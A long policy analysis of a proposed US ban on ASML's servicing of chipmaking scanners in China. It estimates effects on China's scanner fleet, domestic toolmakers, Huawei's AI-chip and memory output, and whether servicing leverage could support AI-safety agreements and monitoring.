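The usual count of China's immersion scanners for advanced chips is 343. If Aishengna builds five machines in 2026 and 20 in every later year, it will need about 17 years from the start of 2027 to build as many. If its output instead doubles every year after 2027, its total will reach 305 by the end of 2030 and pass 343 early in 2031. It would still pass 343 in 2031 if it built 12 machines in 2026 instead of five.

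These dates assume that each Chinese machine does as much work as an ASML one. If a Chinese machine exposes fewer wafers an hour and stops more often, the fabs need more of them:

| Work done by each Chinese machine | 20 a year from 2027 | Output grows 50% a year after 2027 | Output doubles each year after 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As much as an ASML machine** | 2043 | 2032 | 2031 |
| **Half as much** | 2061 | 2034 | 2032 |
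| **A quarter as much** | 2095 | 2035 | 2033 |

A slow machine doubles the wait if production stays flat but adds only a year if production doubles annually, so the growth rate matters far more than the speed of each machine. Annual doubling would be extraordinary, however, because Aishengna would have to build 160 scanners in 2030, more than ASML shipped in 2025, and 320 in 2031. It would have to do this with suppliers whose delays have limited it to about five machines this year. The 50% column is still optimistic, but it requires only about 68 machines in 2030.

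Poor overlay is harder to make up for by adding more scanners. Ten scanners that misalign layers by 3 nanometres cannot print a layer that must be aligned to within 1.5 nanometres, though a fab could use them for less critical layers.

Chinese machines could also reduce the effect of a service ban long before they replaced the whole fleet. Suppose a ban starts at the beginning of 2028 and ASML's scanners fail at the rate in the central case of the earlier model, which leaves 61% working after three years. China would lose about 134 of its 343 scanners by the end of 2030. If each Chinese machine did half the work of an ASML one, the Chinese machines built by then would make up for about 42 of the lost scanners at flat production, 84 with 50% growth and 152 with annual doubling. Only annual doubling would cover the loss, and only for layers that the Chinese machines could print accurately enough.

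### The argument that a ban would help Chinese toolmakers

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML would lose business under the bill, but independent analysts make the same argument. Lin Qingyuan of the research firm Bernstein told the Financial Times that if restrictions push fabs to work with local scanner makers, those makers could improve much faster than expected.

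Toolmakers perfect a scanner inside a working fab. Their engineers need thousands of real wafers to find out why a machine drifts or leaves defects, and this testing takes up the fab's time and ruins chips. A fab with reliable ASML scanners has little reason to accept those losses. According to AI Futures Project, a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic scanner in its fab.

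Nikon's experience fits this account. @lithos_graphein rates its immersion scanners as highly as ASML's but says advanced fabs won't adopt them. Nikon sold 11 in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next. @lithos_graphein concludes that letting ASML sell some immersion scanners in China would keep every Chinese rival out of the market. He also expects the chips China makes on them to become obsolete anyway, so on this view American policymakers have no need to hurry.

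If Aishengna took over ASML's servicing, he warns, it would learn from the scanners' data how ASML improves its machines. The data could well help, since Aishengna has few machines of its own to learn from. But Chinese engineers can already dismantle ASML scanners that Chinese companies own, so a ban would give them new access only to data and routine repair work. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, argue that the know-how ASML and its suppliers have built up over decades limits what anyone can learn by copying a machine. They are writing about EUV, but much of this also applies to immersion scanners, whose lenses Chinese engineers can measure without learning how to polish them.

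### The argument that a ban would slow them down

CNAS answers that Beijing has been committed to making its own chips for more than a decade, so new restrictions cannot motivate it much more. History supports CNAS on this point. The Made in China 2025 plan called for domestic immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. China set those targets years before the American controls of 2022, and missed the one for immersion scanners.

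But fab managers don't necessarily share the government's commitment. Beijing can want a Chinese scanner for 20 years while SMIC keeps buying from ASML because ASML's machines produce more working chips. Huawei began backing Chinese toolmakers after American rules cut it off from TSMC in September 2020, and it now coordinates much of the lithography effort. A service ban could change SMIC's priorities in the same way, even if it didn't change the government's.

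CNAS's argument that repairs would take scarce engineers away from developing new machines is stronger. How much this would matter depends on how far the two jobs need the same people. Most repairs need field service engineers, while Aishengna's hardest problems are in optics, lasers and control software. Repair and development teams would compete most for the few specialists who can diagnose an overlay fault. Those specialists would also learn from the repairs, which would later make up for some of the development time Aishengna lost.

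Chiu goes further than CNAS and argues that servicing by allied and American companies itself speeds up Chinese toolmakers. This could happen because fabs whose ASML scanners run well earn more money, can spare more production time for trials of Chinese machines, and can compare the results with those of a properly calibrated scanner. Local engineers also learn the trade while working for ASML. But servicing may also make Aishengna's machine harder to sell, even as it helps the company build a better prototype, because fabs with well-serviced ASML scanners have less reason to buy the Chinese machine after the trial.

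The Senate version of the MATCH Act would restrict supplies to Chinese toolmakers as well as to fabs, and Aishengna reportedly still imports critical parts from Japan. A law that ended ASML's servicing and cut off those parts would raise demand for Chinese scanners but make them harder to build.

### What evidence exists

The closest precedent is the 2022 withdrawal of American toolmakers from advanced-node fabs. Chinese makers' share of equipment purchases more than tripled over the next three years, which favours ASML's argument. However, the controls stopped American sales as well as servicing, and subsidies were also rising, so the effect of losing service alone is unclear.

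Losing a supplier does not by itself produce a replacement if the machine is hard enough to build. KLA had to leave advanced-node fabs along with the other suppliers, yet Chinese makers have only 25% of the Chinese market for measurement equipment. Scanners are even harder to build than measurement equipment.

So far, the threat of a ban seems to have led Chinese chipmakers mainly to buy more from ASML. The Next Web reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of its machines for three years of expansion. SMIC started testing a Chinese scanner in September 2025, but that was before Congress took up the bill, and SMIC was already unable to buy ASML's best machines. Neither the stockpiling nor the test shows what fabs would do if their existing scanners lost support.

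Aishengna's production problems are a better guide to the next few years. If late components are limiting it to about five machines in 2026, stronger demand would not raise its output to 50 in 2027. Lens and laser suppliers would take time to respond to that demand, and each new scanner would then need a year or more of adjustment in a fab. A ban would therefore probably do little to raise Chinese scanner output before about 2029, while the foreign machines already in China would start to deteriorate much sooner. It would help Chinese toolmakers mostly in the 2030s.

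Several kinds of evidence could show whether a service ban would speed up Chinese replacements. ASML's argument would look right if, after a ban, SMIC moved Chinese scanners from trials to commercial production and let Aishengna's engineers work on its main lines. If Aishengna instead missed its target of 20 machines because its staff had gone to repair ASML's, that would support CNAS's argument. Chiu's claim can be tested without a ban by checking whether Chinese scanners improve faster in fabs where ASML still provides full service. Outsiders could learn some of this from job advertisements and patents. The best evidence would be throughput and yield data from Chinese scanners in production, but no fab has published any.

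## How much AI-chip output depends on foreign machines

All of China's advanced AI chips are made using ASML's scanners, but making them takes only a small share of the scanners in China. Meeting Huawei's reported target for 2026 would take between one and 20 immersion scanners, out of about 270 ASML machines thought capable of the work. A servicing ban would therefore probably have little effect on AI-chip output for several years, unless China tried to expand that output greatly or the ban disrupted the supply of memory.

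### From scanners to chips

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 90 or so immersion scanners Chinese companies probably bought in 2024 could support several million 7-nanometre wafers a year. Each scanner would make 2.4 million passes a year if it exposed 275 wafers an hour without stopping, where a pass is one exposure of one whole wafer. The institute concludes that China's whole fleet will almost certainly be able to print the 1.6 million logic dies Huawei wants in 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and Huawei's current AI processors contain two each, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for 800,000 processors.

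The number of scanners this takes is:

scanners = (dies wanted ÷ working dies per wafer) × passes per wafer ÷ passes per scanner per year

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates that each logic die in the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, measures about 400 square millimetres. About 143 whole dies fit on a 300-millimetre wafer.

Not all of them work. If defects land at random, the share of dies without one is:

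Y = e^(−D × A)

SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's 7-nanometre process has about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, around double the figure for two of TSMC's processes, Tom's Hardware reports. At that defect density, 57% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, or 82 per wafer.

This is the optimistic case, because Epoch AI believes SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3, its newest and densest process. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3 yields will be too low for large AI chips, even though the process works for phone processors. Poor yields are likely, but that claim looks too strong, since Epoch AI says one version of the 950 was in mass production by early 2026. The pessimistic case uses a 20% yield, the lowest figure the American Enterprise Institute gives for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, which leaves 29 working dies per wafer.

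Estimates of the passes each wafer needs also differ widely. According to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, ASML counted 34 lithography steps at 7 nanometres with immersion scanners, compared with nine using EUV. ASML probably counted only the finest layers, because the American Enterprise Institute gives more than 80 steps for a complete chip. An analysis on the forum SemiWiki suggests that the two lowest wiring layers in SMIC's earlier N+2 process need four exposures each, one to print the lines and three to cut them. If a dozen critical layers each needed four exposures and the other 68 steps one each, a wafer would make 116 passes. That is a high estimate, since dry scanners can print many of the coarser layers.

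No scanner reaches the ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year, because scanners stop for maintenance, wait for wafers, expose test wafers and slow down for difficult layers. Half the ceiling, or 1.2 million passes, is a cautious estimate that allows for these losses.

| Immersion scanners needed | Optimistic yield (57%), 34 passes | Optimistic yield, 116 passes | Pessimistic yield (20%), 34 passes | Pessimistic yield, 116 passes |
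|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.6 million dies a year** | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| **16 million dies a year** | 6 | 19 | 16 | 53 |

The largest number in the table is only a fifth of the 270 ASML scanners. The AI Futures Project says China imported only about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, which is hard to reconcile with ASML's deliveries unless it excludes dry scanners. If the fleet were 180 machines, meeting ten times the target would still take less than a third of them.

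Die size could change the result more than any of these factors. The older Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and about 80 fit on a wafer. At the defect density implied by the pessimistic case, 7% of them would work. Making 1.6 million would then take 28 scanners, five times as many as for the smaller die. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the die for the 950 mainly to improve yields as it came to depend more on SMIC.

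### A check against SMIC's capacity

The calculation could still be too low if real production lines use far more scanners than they need in theory. SMIC's total capacity provides a check that does not depend on the number of passes or the speed of the machines. The SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year, which it described as a conservative estimate.

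Huawei's target requires about 19,500 wafers a year at the optimistic yield and 55,000 at the pessimistic one, or 3% to 8% of SMIC's advanced capacity. Even if SMIC's advanced lines used all 270 ASML scanners, which they do not, that share would be seven to 21 machines. Patel and colleagues likewise found that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with less than 10% of its capacity.

Reaching ten times the target looks more demanding by this method, since it would take 27% of SMIC's advanced capacity at the optimistic yield and 76% at the pessimistic one. China may have plenty of scanners for that, but SMIC would have to move some of them from other fabs or other products, along with the etching, deposition and measurement machines used with them.

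### Putting AI chips first

The Chinese government could respond to a servicing ban by prioritizing some chips over others. Fabs could reserve their best engineers and scarce laser chambers for the lines that make AI processors. Most of the lost output would then be consumer memory and chips for phones and cars.

Phone processors are the obvious chips to cut if SMIC loses advanced capacity, because it makes them on the same kind of line as AI chips. Patel and colleagues see no strategic reason for Huawei to keep making them, since China would still have phones from companies such as Oppo and Xiaomi, whose processors TSMC can still make. Patel and colleagues estimate that AI chips would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's 60,000 advanced wafers a month, even if SMIC made millions of Ascend dies a month. On those numbers, SMIC could lose two-thirds of its advanced capacity before it had to cut AI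 chips.

The obstacle to shifting more capacity to AI chips is money. Patel and colleagues say SMIC gave AI chips a small share of its capacity in 2025 because small phone dies have better yields and make better business sense. Huawei would also lose phone sales. The state would have to compensate the companies or overrule them. That is plausible for a product it considers strategic, but less plausible if it meant cutting back every other kind of chip at once.

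If SMIC's advanced scanners declined as in the central case of the earlier 100-scanner model, they could meet Huawei's 2026 target for more than ten years, even with pessimistic yields. They could sustain ten times that output for only about two years with pessimistic yields, or six with optimistic ones. Twice as many failures would halve these periods. Borrowing scanners from other fabs, which these estimates don't include, would extend them.

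This model is too simple to support a reliable ten-year forecast, but the difference between the two levels of output is large enough to matter for policy. A servicing ban would do little to limit AI-chip output at today's volumes, because China could first cut production of many other chips. The ban would limit AI-chip output much sooner if AI chips already used most of the advanced capacity when it began.

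### Scanners are not interchangeable

In a count of machines, a scanner with an overlay of 1.4 nanometres counts the same as one with 2.4, but a fab needs its most accurate machines for the critical layers. At ten times the target, with pessimistic yields, the 34 critical passes would occupy about 16 scanners and the remaining 82 passes about 37, so the fab would need few very accurate machines too. Patel and colleagues consider the common NXT:1980 good enough for 7-nanometre chips if the fab accepts the cost.

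Matching the machines to each other is harder. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, notes that two layers usually line up much better if the same machine exposes both, but that fabs can't arrange this in high-volume production. A fab making AI chips in small numbers might manage it by keeping each batch of wafers on one scanner for its critical layers. If that scanner failed, its half-finished wafers would have to wait or continue on a machine with slightly different errors.

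A line with only six scanners loses a sixth of its lithography capacity whenever one stops, and a month's wait for a part would be expensive. In practice, a chipmaker therefore needs a few more machines than the table gives, plus a stock of spare parts.

Other machines may limit output before scanners do. A line runs only as fast as its slowest step, so if ten etching machines of one kind are all fully used and three fail, output falls by 30% however many scanners are working. Losing a measurement machine may not stop the line, but the fab would be slower to notice problems, and undetected defects affect large dies most.

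A government could move these machines between fabs too, but each one would have to be installed and calibrated at its new site, and toolmakers' engineers are most useful for this kind of work. YMTC has grown since 2022 without American engineers but with Japanese support, so a ban that also removed Japanese engineers could affect AI chips sooner than the scanner calculation suggests.

### Memory and packaging

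The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output more than SMIC's die production does. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that SMIC could supply enough dies for more than five million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if there were enough memory for them. They expected Huawei to make fewer than a million AI chips because CXMT, the main Chinese supplier of HBM, would produce only about two million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 processors.

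Huawei has partly avoided this limit. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, using four sources of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ascend 950PR** | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| **Ascend 910C** | Foreign HBM stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| **Ascend 950DT** | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| **Ascend 950DT** | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

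Only 16% of these processors use Chinese HBM. Huawei built the 950PR, which has slower memory, for the stage in which a model reads a prompt, where memory speed matters less, although Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading models. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, so further growth in chip output depends on Chinese memory makers, smuggling or more chips with slower memory.

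Letting memory chips bear the loss could also limit AI-chip output, because HBM is made of DRAM. CXMT could make less memory for laptops but would have to protect its HBM lines. SemiAnalysis expects it to assign 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. If each scanner makes 1.2 million passes a year, 100,000 wafers a month would occupy one scanner for every immersion pass in the process, or 15 scanners for a process with 15 passes. HBM could therefore need more scanners than the logic dies do.

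Making HBM also requires machines that etch deep holes through each DRAM die and fill them with copper to connect the stacked dies. According to Epoch AI, US controls cover Lam's machines for the etching step but not Tokyo Electron's. Patel and colleagues say CXMT can still buy leading equipment for these connections from Japanese suppliers.

A servicing ban might therefore limit AI-chip output through memory well before it did so through lithography. CXMT has to install and adjust a great deal of equipment to increase its HBM output, and new lines suffered most when suppliers withdrew in 2018 and 2022. The effect would be softened because Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching and deposition, and because CXMT stockpiled what Patel and colleagues describe as years' worth of tools in 2024, when it feared that Washington would put it on the Entity List.

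Packaging, which joins the logic dies and memory into one processor, is less likely to limit output. China has large, experienced packaging companies, including JCET and Tongfu, and foreign suppliers can still sell them many of the machines for bonding dies together, because export controls don't cover those machines. Some processors do fail during packaging. If 20% failed, as Epoch AI assumes in estimating Huawei's past use of memory, 1.6 million dies would yield 640,000 working processors instead of 800,000. The risk will grow as Huawei puts more silicon into each processor, because one faulty joint can then waste several good dies and their memory.

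### Huawei's output and China's share of computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million units in 2026, nearly double its estimate of 800,000 for 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expected the same number. That implies about three million dies, well above the American Enterprise Institute's 1.6 million. On the same assumptions as before, SMIC would need between about two and 22 scanners to make them all. The large 910C dies account for most of the upper figure. Some of the dies may instead come from the 2.9 million that TSMC made for Huawei in breach of US export controls, though Patel and colleagues expected that stock to run out by mid-2026.

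Demand exceeds this supply. Huawei admitted this at its annual conference in September, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can produce. That order alone equals half of Epoch AI's estimate for the 950DT in 2026. Huawei still plans to release two successors in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

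Unit counts overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's because Huawei's chips are weaker. Epoch AI converts both companies' output into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million units come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's production in 2026. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the estimate. Fedasiuk and Torres, who also wrote the American Enterprise Institute's report, say Huawei is about to make advanced AI chips by the millions (*In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, 2026). This is consistent with Epoch AI's unit count but gives little idea of the chips' total computing power.

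By contrast, the Council on Foreign Relations understates Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's when it says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. A hundred times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The council must have started from a much lower estimate.

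Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power depend on what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate based on where chips end up. It puts about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. Smuggled chips may have provided roughly a third of China's total by the end of 2025.

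Individual data centres show a similar gap. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on Ascend chips and has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, last updated in November 2026. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

A servicing ban that stopped all production of Ascend chips would still leave China with its existing processors and whatever it could import, smuggle or rent. American decisions about chip exports could easily outweigh the effect of such a ban. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

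### When expansion would need the whole fleet

Huawei's dependence on scanners will grow if Chinese memory makers succeed. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes China processes two million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, 14 to 20 times its 2026 output.

Better chip designs would not greatly reduce the amount of silicon needed. Epoch AI expects most of Huawei's gains before 2030 to come from putting more or larger dies in each processor, since SMIC's next process will pack transistors only about 20% more densely. An Ascend 950 contains two dies and equals about half an H100, so 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents would need as much silicon as roughly 48 million to 71 million of today's dies.

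At the optimistic yield, SMIC would have to process about 48,000 to 72,000 wafers a month for AI chips alone. Patel and colleagues forecast that it would have advanced capacity of 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, so this is feasible if SMIC gives up nearly all its other advanced production. At the pessimistic yield, it would need to process 137,000 to 205,000 wafers a month, which would occupy about 160 to 240 scanners at 116 passes per wafer. Yields should be well above 20% by 2030, which makes the higher figures unlikely. Still, an expansion of this size could use most of SMIC's advanced lines and a large part of China's scanner fleet, leaving little production of less important chips to cut.

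If a ban began in 2027, the older scanners would have been deteriorating for three years by 2030, while SMIC and CXMT tried to set up new lines without the manufacturers' engineers. Chinese scanners might make up for some of the loss, at least on the coarser layers. For AI chips, ending servicing would probably mainly keep China from reaching output on this scale. It would have much less effect on the one or two million processors a year that Huawei can make now.

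## Whether servicing limits could serve AI safety

A ban on servicing would probably do little for AI safety by itself. It would not slow Chinese AI much in the next few years, and it would not slow American AI at all. Servicing could be more useful as something to trade for limits on AI that both countries accept, or as a source of information about what Chinese fabs are doing. Both uses require foreign engineers to stay in China, at least for now.

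### A national lead and a safety aim

People who defend the limits mostly want to protect a national lead. The House Select Committee on the CCP objects that toolmakers sold machines and maintenance to the companies behind China's plans for military and economic dominance. CNAS wants to end maintenance so that democratic countries keep their advantage in computing power, and it calls American technological dominance a strategic imperative. ChinaTalk advises readers to judge the MATCH Act by whether they think the largest possible lead over China in chips and AI is critical to national security. These arguments don't depend on whether AI itself becomes less dangerous.

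A safety aim would be to lower the risk from dangerous AI, whoever builds it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that any actor who built AI far more capable than people before anyone knew how to control it would threaten everyone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that companies will do this. Their draft treaty would therefore restrict AI training in both the United States and China. It would also use export controls on AI chips and chipmaking inputs, mainly against countries that did not join.

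The national-security and AI-safety aims overlap. Someone worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons may want the Chinese military to have fewer chips for much the same reasons as the House committee. But the aims differ on American AI. If a ban put American companies further ahead and they used the lead to train more powerful models sooner, it would succeed as a national-security policy but might fail as a safety policy. Limits that also applied to American companies would serve safety but work against keeping an American lead.

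The draft treaty would require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's 2026 output would be enough for about 55,000 groups of that size, and Nvidia's for more than 1.4 million. A policy aimed only at safety would therefore have to deal mostly with Nvidia's chips.

### Delay

The simplest safety argument for a ban is that if Chinese developers had fewer chips, American developers could spend longer testing their models without being overtaken. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and a larger gap would allow a longer pause.

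How much time a ban would buy depends on how much computing power it took away. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold each year as methods improve. If a developer loses a share s of its computing power and nothing else changes, better methods make up for the loss after:

delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln 3

Losing half its computing power would set a developer back seven to eight months, and losing a tenth would set it back about five weeks. If the developer were also doubling its stock of chips every year, the delays would shrink to under five months and about three weeks.

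In its first few years, a ban would probably cause a delay of weeks at most. AI chips take only a small share of the machine time in Chinese fabs, and Chinese companies also import, smuggle and rent computing power. The delay could grow to several months around 2030 if the ban kept Huawei from expanding its output as much as it hopes to.

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, doubt that restricting hardware slows Chinese AI much. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export rules. Tencent compensated by using less precise numbers and splitting the model efficiently across many chips. Gupta and colleagues report that the model matched the best open models of the time on several tests. This is good evidence that a capable developer can work with worse chips, but weaker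 evidence that it can cope with a shortage of them. The H20 also had more memory than the usual version of the H100, which helps with large models. American developers can use the same methods on more chips, so a shortage would still leave Chinese companies behind.

Extra time improves safety only if the leading developers use it to be more careful. A company that is a year ahead of its Chinese competitors may be only weeks ahead of another American company, and a servicing ban would not relieve the pressure from that American rival. According to Scher and colleagues, AI companies that fear a catastrophe but keep going are caught in a collective action problem. They were writing three years after the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips, and they still saw the industry as racing. This is weak evidence, because the race might have been worse without the controls,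 but it gives little reason to expect companies to slow down voluntarily. A law requiring all American developers to test their models more thoroughly could make use of the time, but the MATCH Act contains no such requirement.

A ban could also make the rivalry worse. CNAS accepts that China would retaliate against a comprehensive restriction. The Chinese government might put more money into AI and hide more of the work, and American companies could then cite the Chinese effort as a reason to hurry. Scher and colleagues think large secret state AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that governments might build them once they understood the stakes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that limiting the size of training runs could slow an international race and allow more focus on safety. But those limits would apply to both sides and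 each could check the other, whereas a servicing ban would give China no comparable assurance about American AI.

A better safety argument for delay is that it would leave fewer chips to monitor. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and that tracking gets harder as hardware spreads. If a ban kept Huawei from making a million processors, inspectors would never have to find them. The benefit would be modest while Huawei's output remained far below Nvidia's, but it would last even if American companies wasted the extra months.

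### Bargaining

Governments could instead let ASML's and Tokyo Electron's engineers keep servicing machines in China as long as China met certain conditions. It might have to register its chipmaking machines, report how many AI chips it makes, admit inspectors to its fabs or accept limits on AI training.

A servicing ban would put China's whole chip industry at risk, so China might offer more to avoid one than the effect on AI chips alone would justify. It might agree to register scanners or report output in exchange for several years of reliable service, but it probably would not give up the most advanced AI training unless the United States did too.

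China would first have to believe the threat. Washington did not act on the one it reportedly made in 2024, so a deadline in law would be more convincing. But the engineers work for Dutch and Japanese companies, so the Netherlands and Japan would have to support the threat too. Both countries would be risking their companies' income for an agreement negotiated mainly by Washington and Beijing.

China would also have to believe that servicing would continue, or resume, once it complied. A law that strengthens the threat of withdrawing servicing can make this harder to believe. ChinaTalk points out that no future president could undo the MATCH Act's controls without Congress, which would remove chipmaking equipment from negotiations. It considers this an advantage, but it would be a drawback for a safety agreement, because a president could not offer China a service that Congress had forbidden.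 ChinaTalk thinks the administration might still bargain over how strictly it enforced the law. China would then be relying on lax enforcement, which the next president could end.

Past behaviour by the US and Dutch governments makes the promise harder to believe. ChinaTalk notes that the Biden administration updated its chip controls every year from 2022, so Chinese officials could expect new demands soon after meeting the old ones. The Dutch government partly revoked an export licence for two DUV models in late 2023 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*), so a Chinese fab would have reason to doubt that a valid licence would remain valid.

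One solution is to trade service for inspections in small steps. Each completed inspection could earn a fab three more months of service, so neither side would lose much if the other walked away. ASML could require the fab to return each worn laser chamber before supplying a new one, so that the fab couldn't build up a stock and then expel the inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that shared export controls on AI chips are hard to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement, and a servicing agreement would have the same weakness, even with small steps.

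Finally, the leverage works only if China still needs the engineers when the negotiations take place, and by the early 2030s it may not. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more likely supply bottlenecks are to loosen.

### Use the leverage now or hold it

A simple model shows when waiting for an agreement makes sense. Suppose a government can ban servicing today or hold the threat of a ban in reserve for T years. The safety benefit of banning today is 1. The leverage loses a fixed share d of its value each year, so (1 − d)^T of it remains after T years.

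An agreement then becomes possible with probability p. If it does, the remaining leverage buys m times as much safety as a ban of the same strength would. If it does not, the government imposes the ban late. The expected value of holding is:

(1 − d)^T × (p × m + 1 − p)

Holding is better than banning today if this is more than 1, which requires the chance of an agreement to be above:

p* = ((1 − d)^(−T) − 1) / (m − 1)

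If the leverage loses 20% a year, about half is left after three years. If an agreement is worth three times as much as a ban, the government should wait only if it thinks the chance of an agreement is above 48%. The table gives the break-even chance for other cases, still assuming that an agreement is worth three times as much:

| Leverage lost each year | Agreement possible after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
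|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 6% | 19% | 35% |
| **20%** | 13% | 48% | Never worth waiting |
| **30%** | 21% | 96% | Never worth waiting |

If the leverage shrank by 20% a year, about a fifth of it would be left after seven years, which is roughly consistent with when Chinese replacements are expected. At that rate, waiting five years for an agreement is a mistake even if it is certain to come.

The result depends heavily on how much better an agreement would be than a ban. With a 20% annual loss and a three-year wait, waiting is better than an immediate ban only if the chance of an agreement is above 95%, assuming an agreement is worth twice as much as a ban. If it is worth ten times as much, the threshold falls to 11%. Ten times is not an extreme assumption if a ban would delay Chinese AI by only a few weeks. If a ban would make AI more dangerous by intensifying the race, waiting is better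 whatever the chance of an agreement. If an agreement is impossible and a ban would help a little, an immediate ban is better.

The model leaves out two considerations that favour acting early. A government could ban servicing now and offer to restore it later, so a ban might not use up all the leverage. A public threat also gives Chinese fabs a reason to stockpile parts and train their own engineers, so unused leverage may decline faster than it would if nobody had mentioned a ban.

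### A ban or a licence with conditions

A government can keep this leverage while allowing servicing only under certain conditions. It can issue licences that expire and attach conditions to the next ones. It does not need a new law to threaten to let a licence lapse, and it can restore service by issuing another. The softened version of the MATCH Act would allow such conditions if its wording on servicing stays in the final text.

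Officials could require ASML to service only scanners whose serial numbers and locations the owner had registered, to account for major parts, and to stop work if a machine moved without notice. If China exceeded an agreed number of AI chips, officials could suspend service only at the fab responsible. A complete ban on servicing would rule out this kind of proportionate response, because there would be no service left to suspend.

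These conditions would bind ASML, but not SMIC. If SMIC refused to let ASML report the location of the scanners, ASML would have to stop servicing them, and the licence would in effect become a ban. Conditions China had accepted in an agreement would be more likely to last than ones Washington wrote alone. The conditions would also have to be narrow, because if officials used them to collect commercial secrets or military intelligence, China would have good reason to treat ASML's engineers as spies.

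### What toolmakers can see

Servicing gives a toolmaker regular information about a fab. When an ASML machine fails, the company's engineers work on site while a specialist elsewhere examines the machine's data and directs the repair. Exposure records could show how heavily a scanner is used and whether the fab is using multi-patterning. Orders for parts give a rougher measure of use, since a busy scanner needs a new laser chamber about once a year.

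Fouquet used this as an argument against a ban in November 2026. According to 王's article, he said that ASML knows the true condition of its machines through maintenance, and that it would lose "control" of the machines if it left Chinese fabs. 快科技 sums up his reasoning as "service is control", but that claim is too strong, because ASML's engineers cannot make SMIC produce fewer AI chips. ASML would still lose information that is hard to get any other way. Outside estimates of China's chip industry vary widely, even on basics such as the number of scanners it has. Better information could help safety if it kept American officials from overestimating Chinese progress and rushing to match it.

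The information is less useful for tracking AI chips in particular. The scanners needed to meet Huawei's reported target for 2026 would use at most about 20 laser chambers a year, out of more than 300 for the whole fleet. A fab could hide a difference of that size in its ordinary orders. Exposure records would help more, but SMIC makes phone processors on the same kind of line as AI chips, so the two could be hard to tell apart. An engineer who spent months in a fab might learn which products it was making, but the fab could try to hide this.

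### Whether ASML has told governments what it knows

A dispute in 2026 showed how a toolmaker might use such information in dealing with a government. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's executives that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, according to a Bloomberg story cited by Gore-Langton. ASML denied ever shipping one there. It argued that nobody could move or run one without the company noticing, because the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing.

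ASML also circulated an internal presentation that counted 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, none of them in China, according to the Bloomberg account in Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. The presentation said the machines communicate continuously with ASML, which lets the company detect interruptions and unusual activity.

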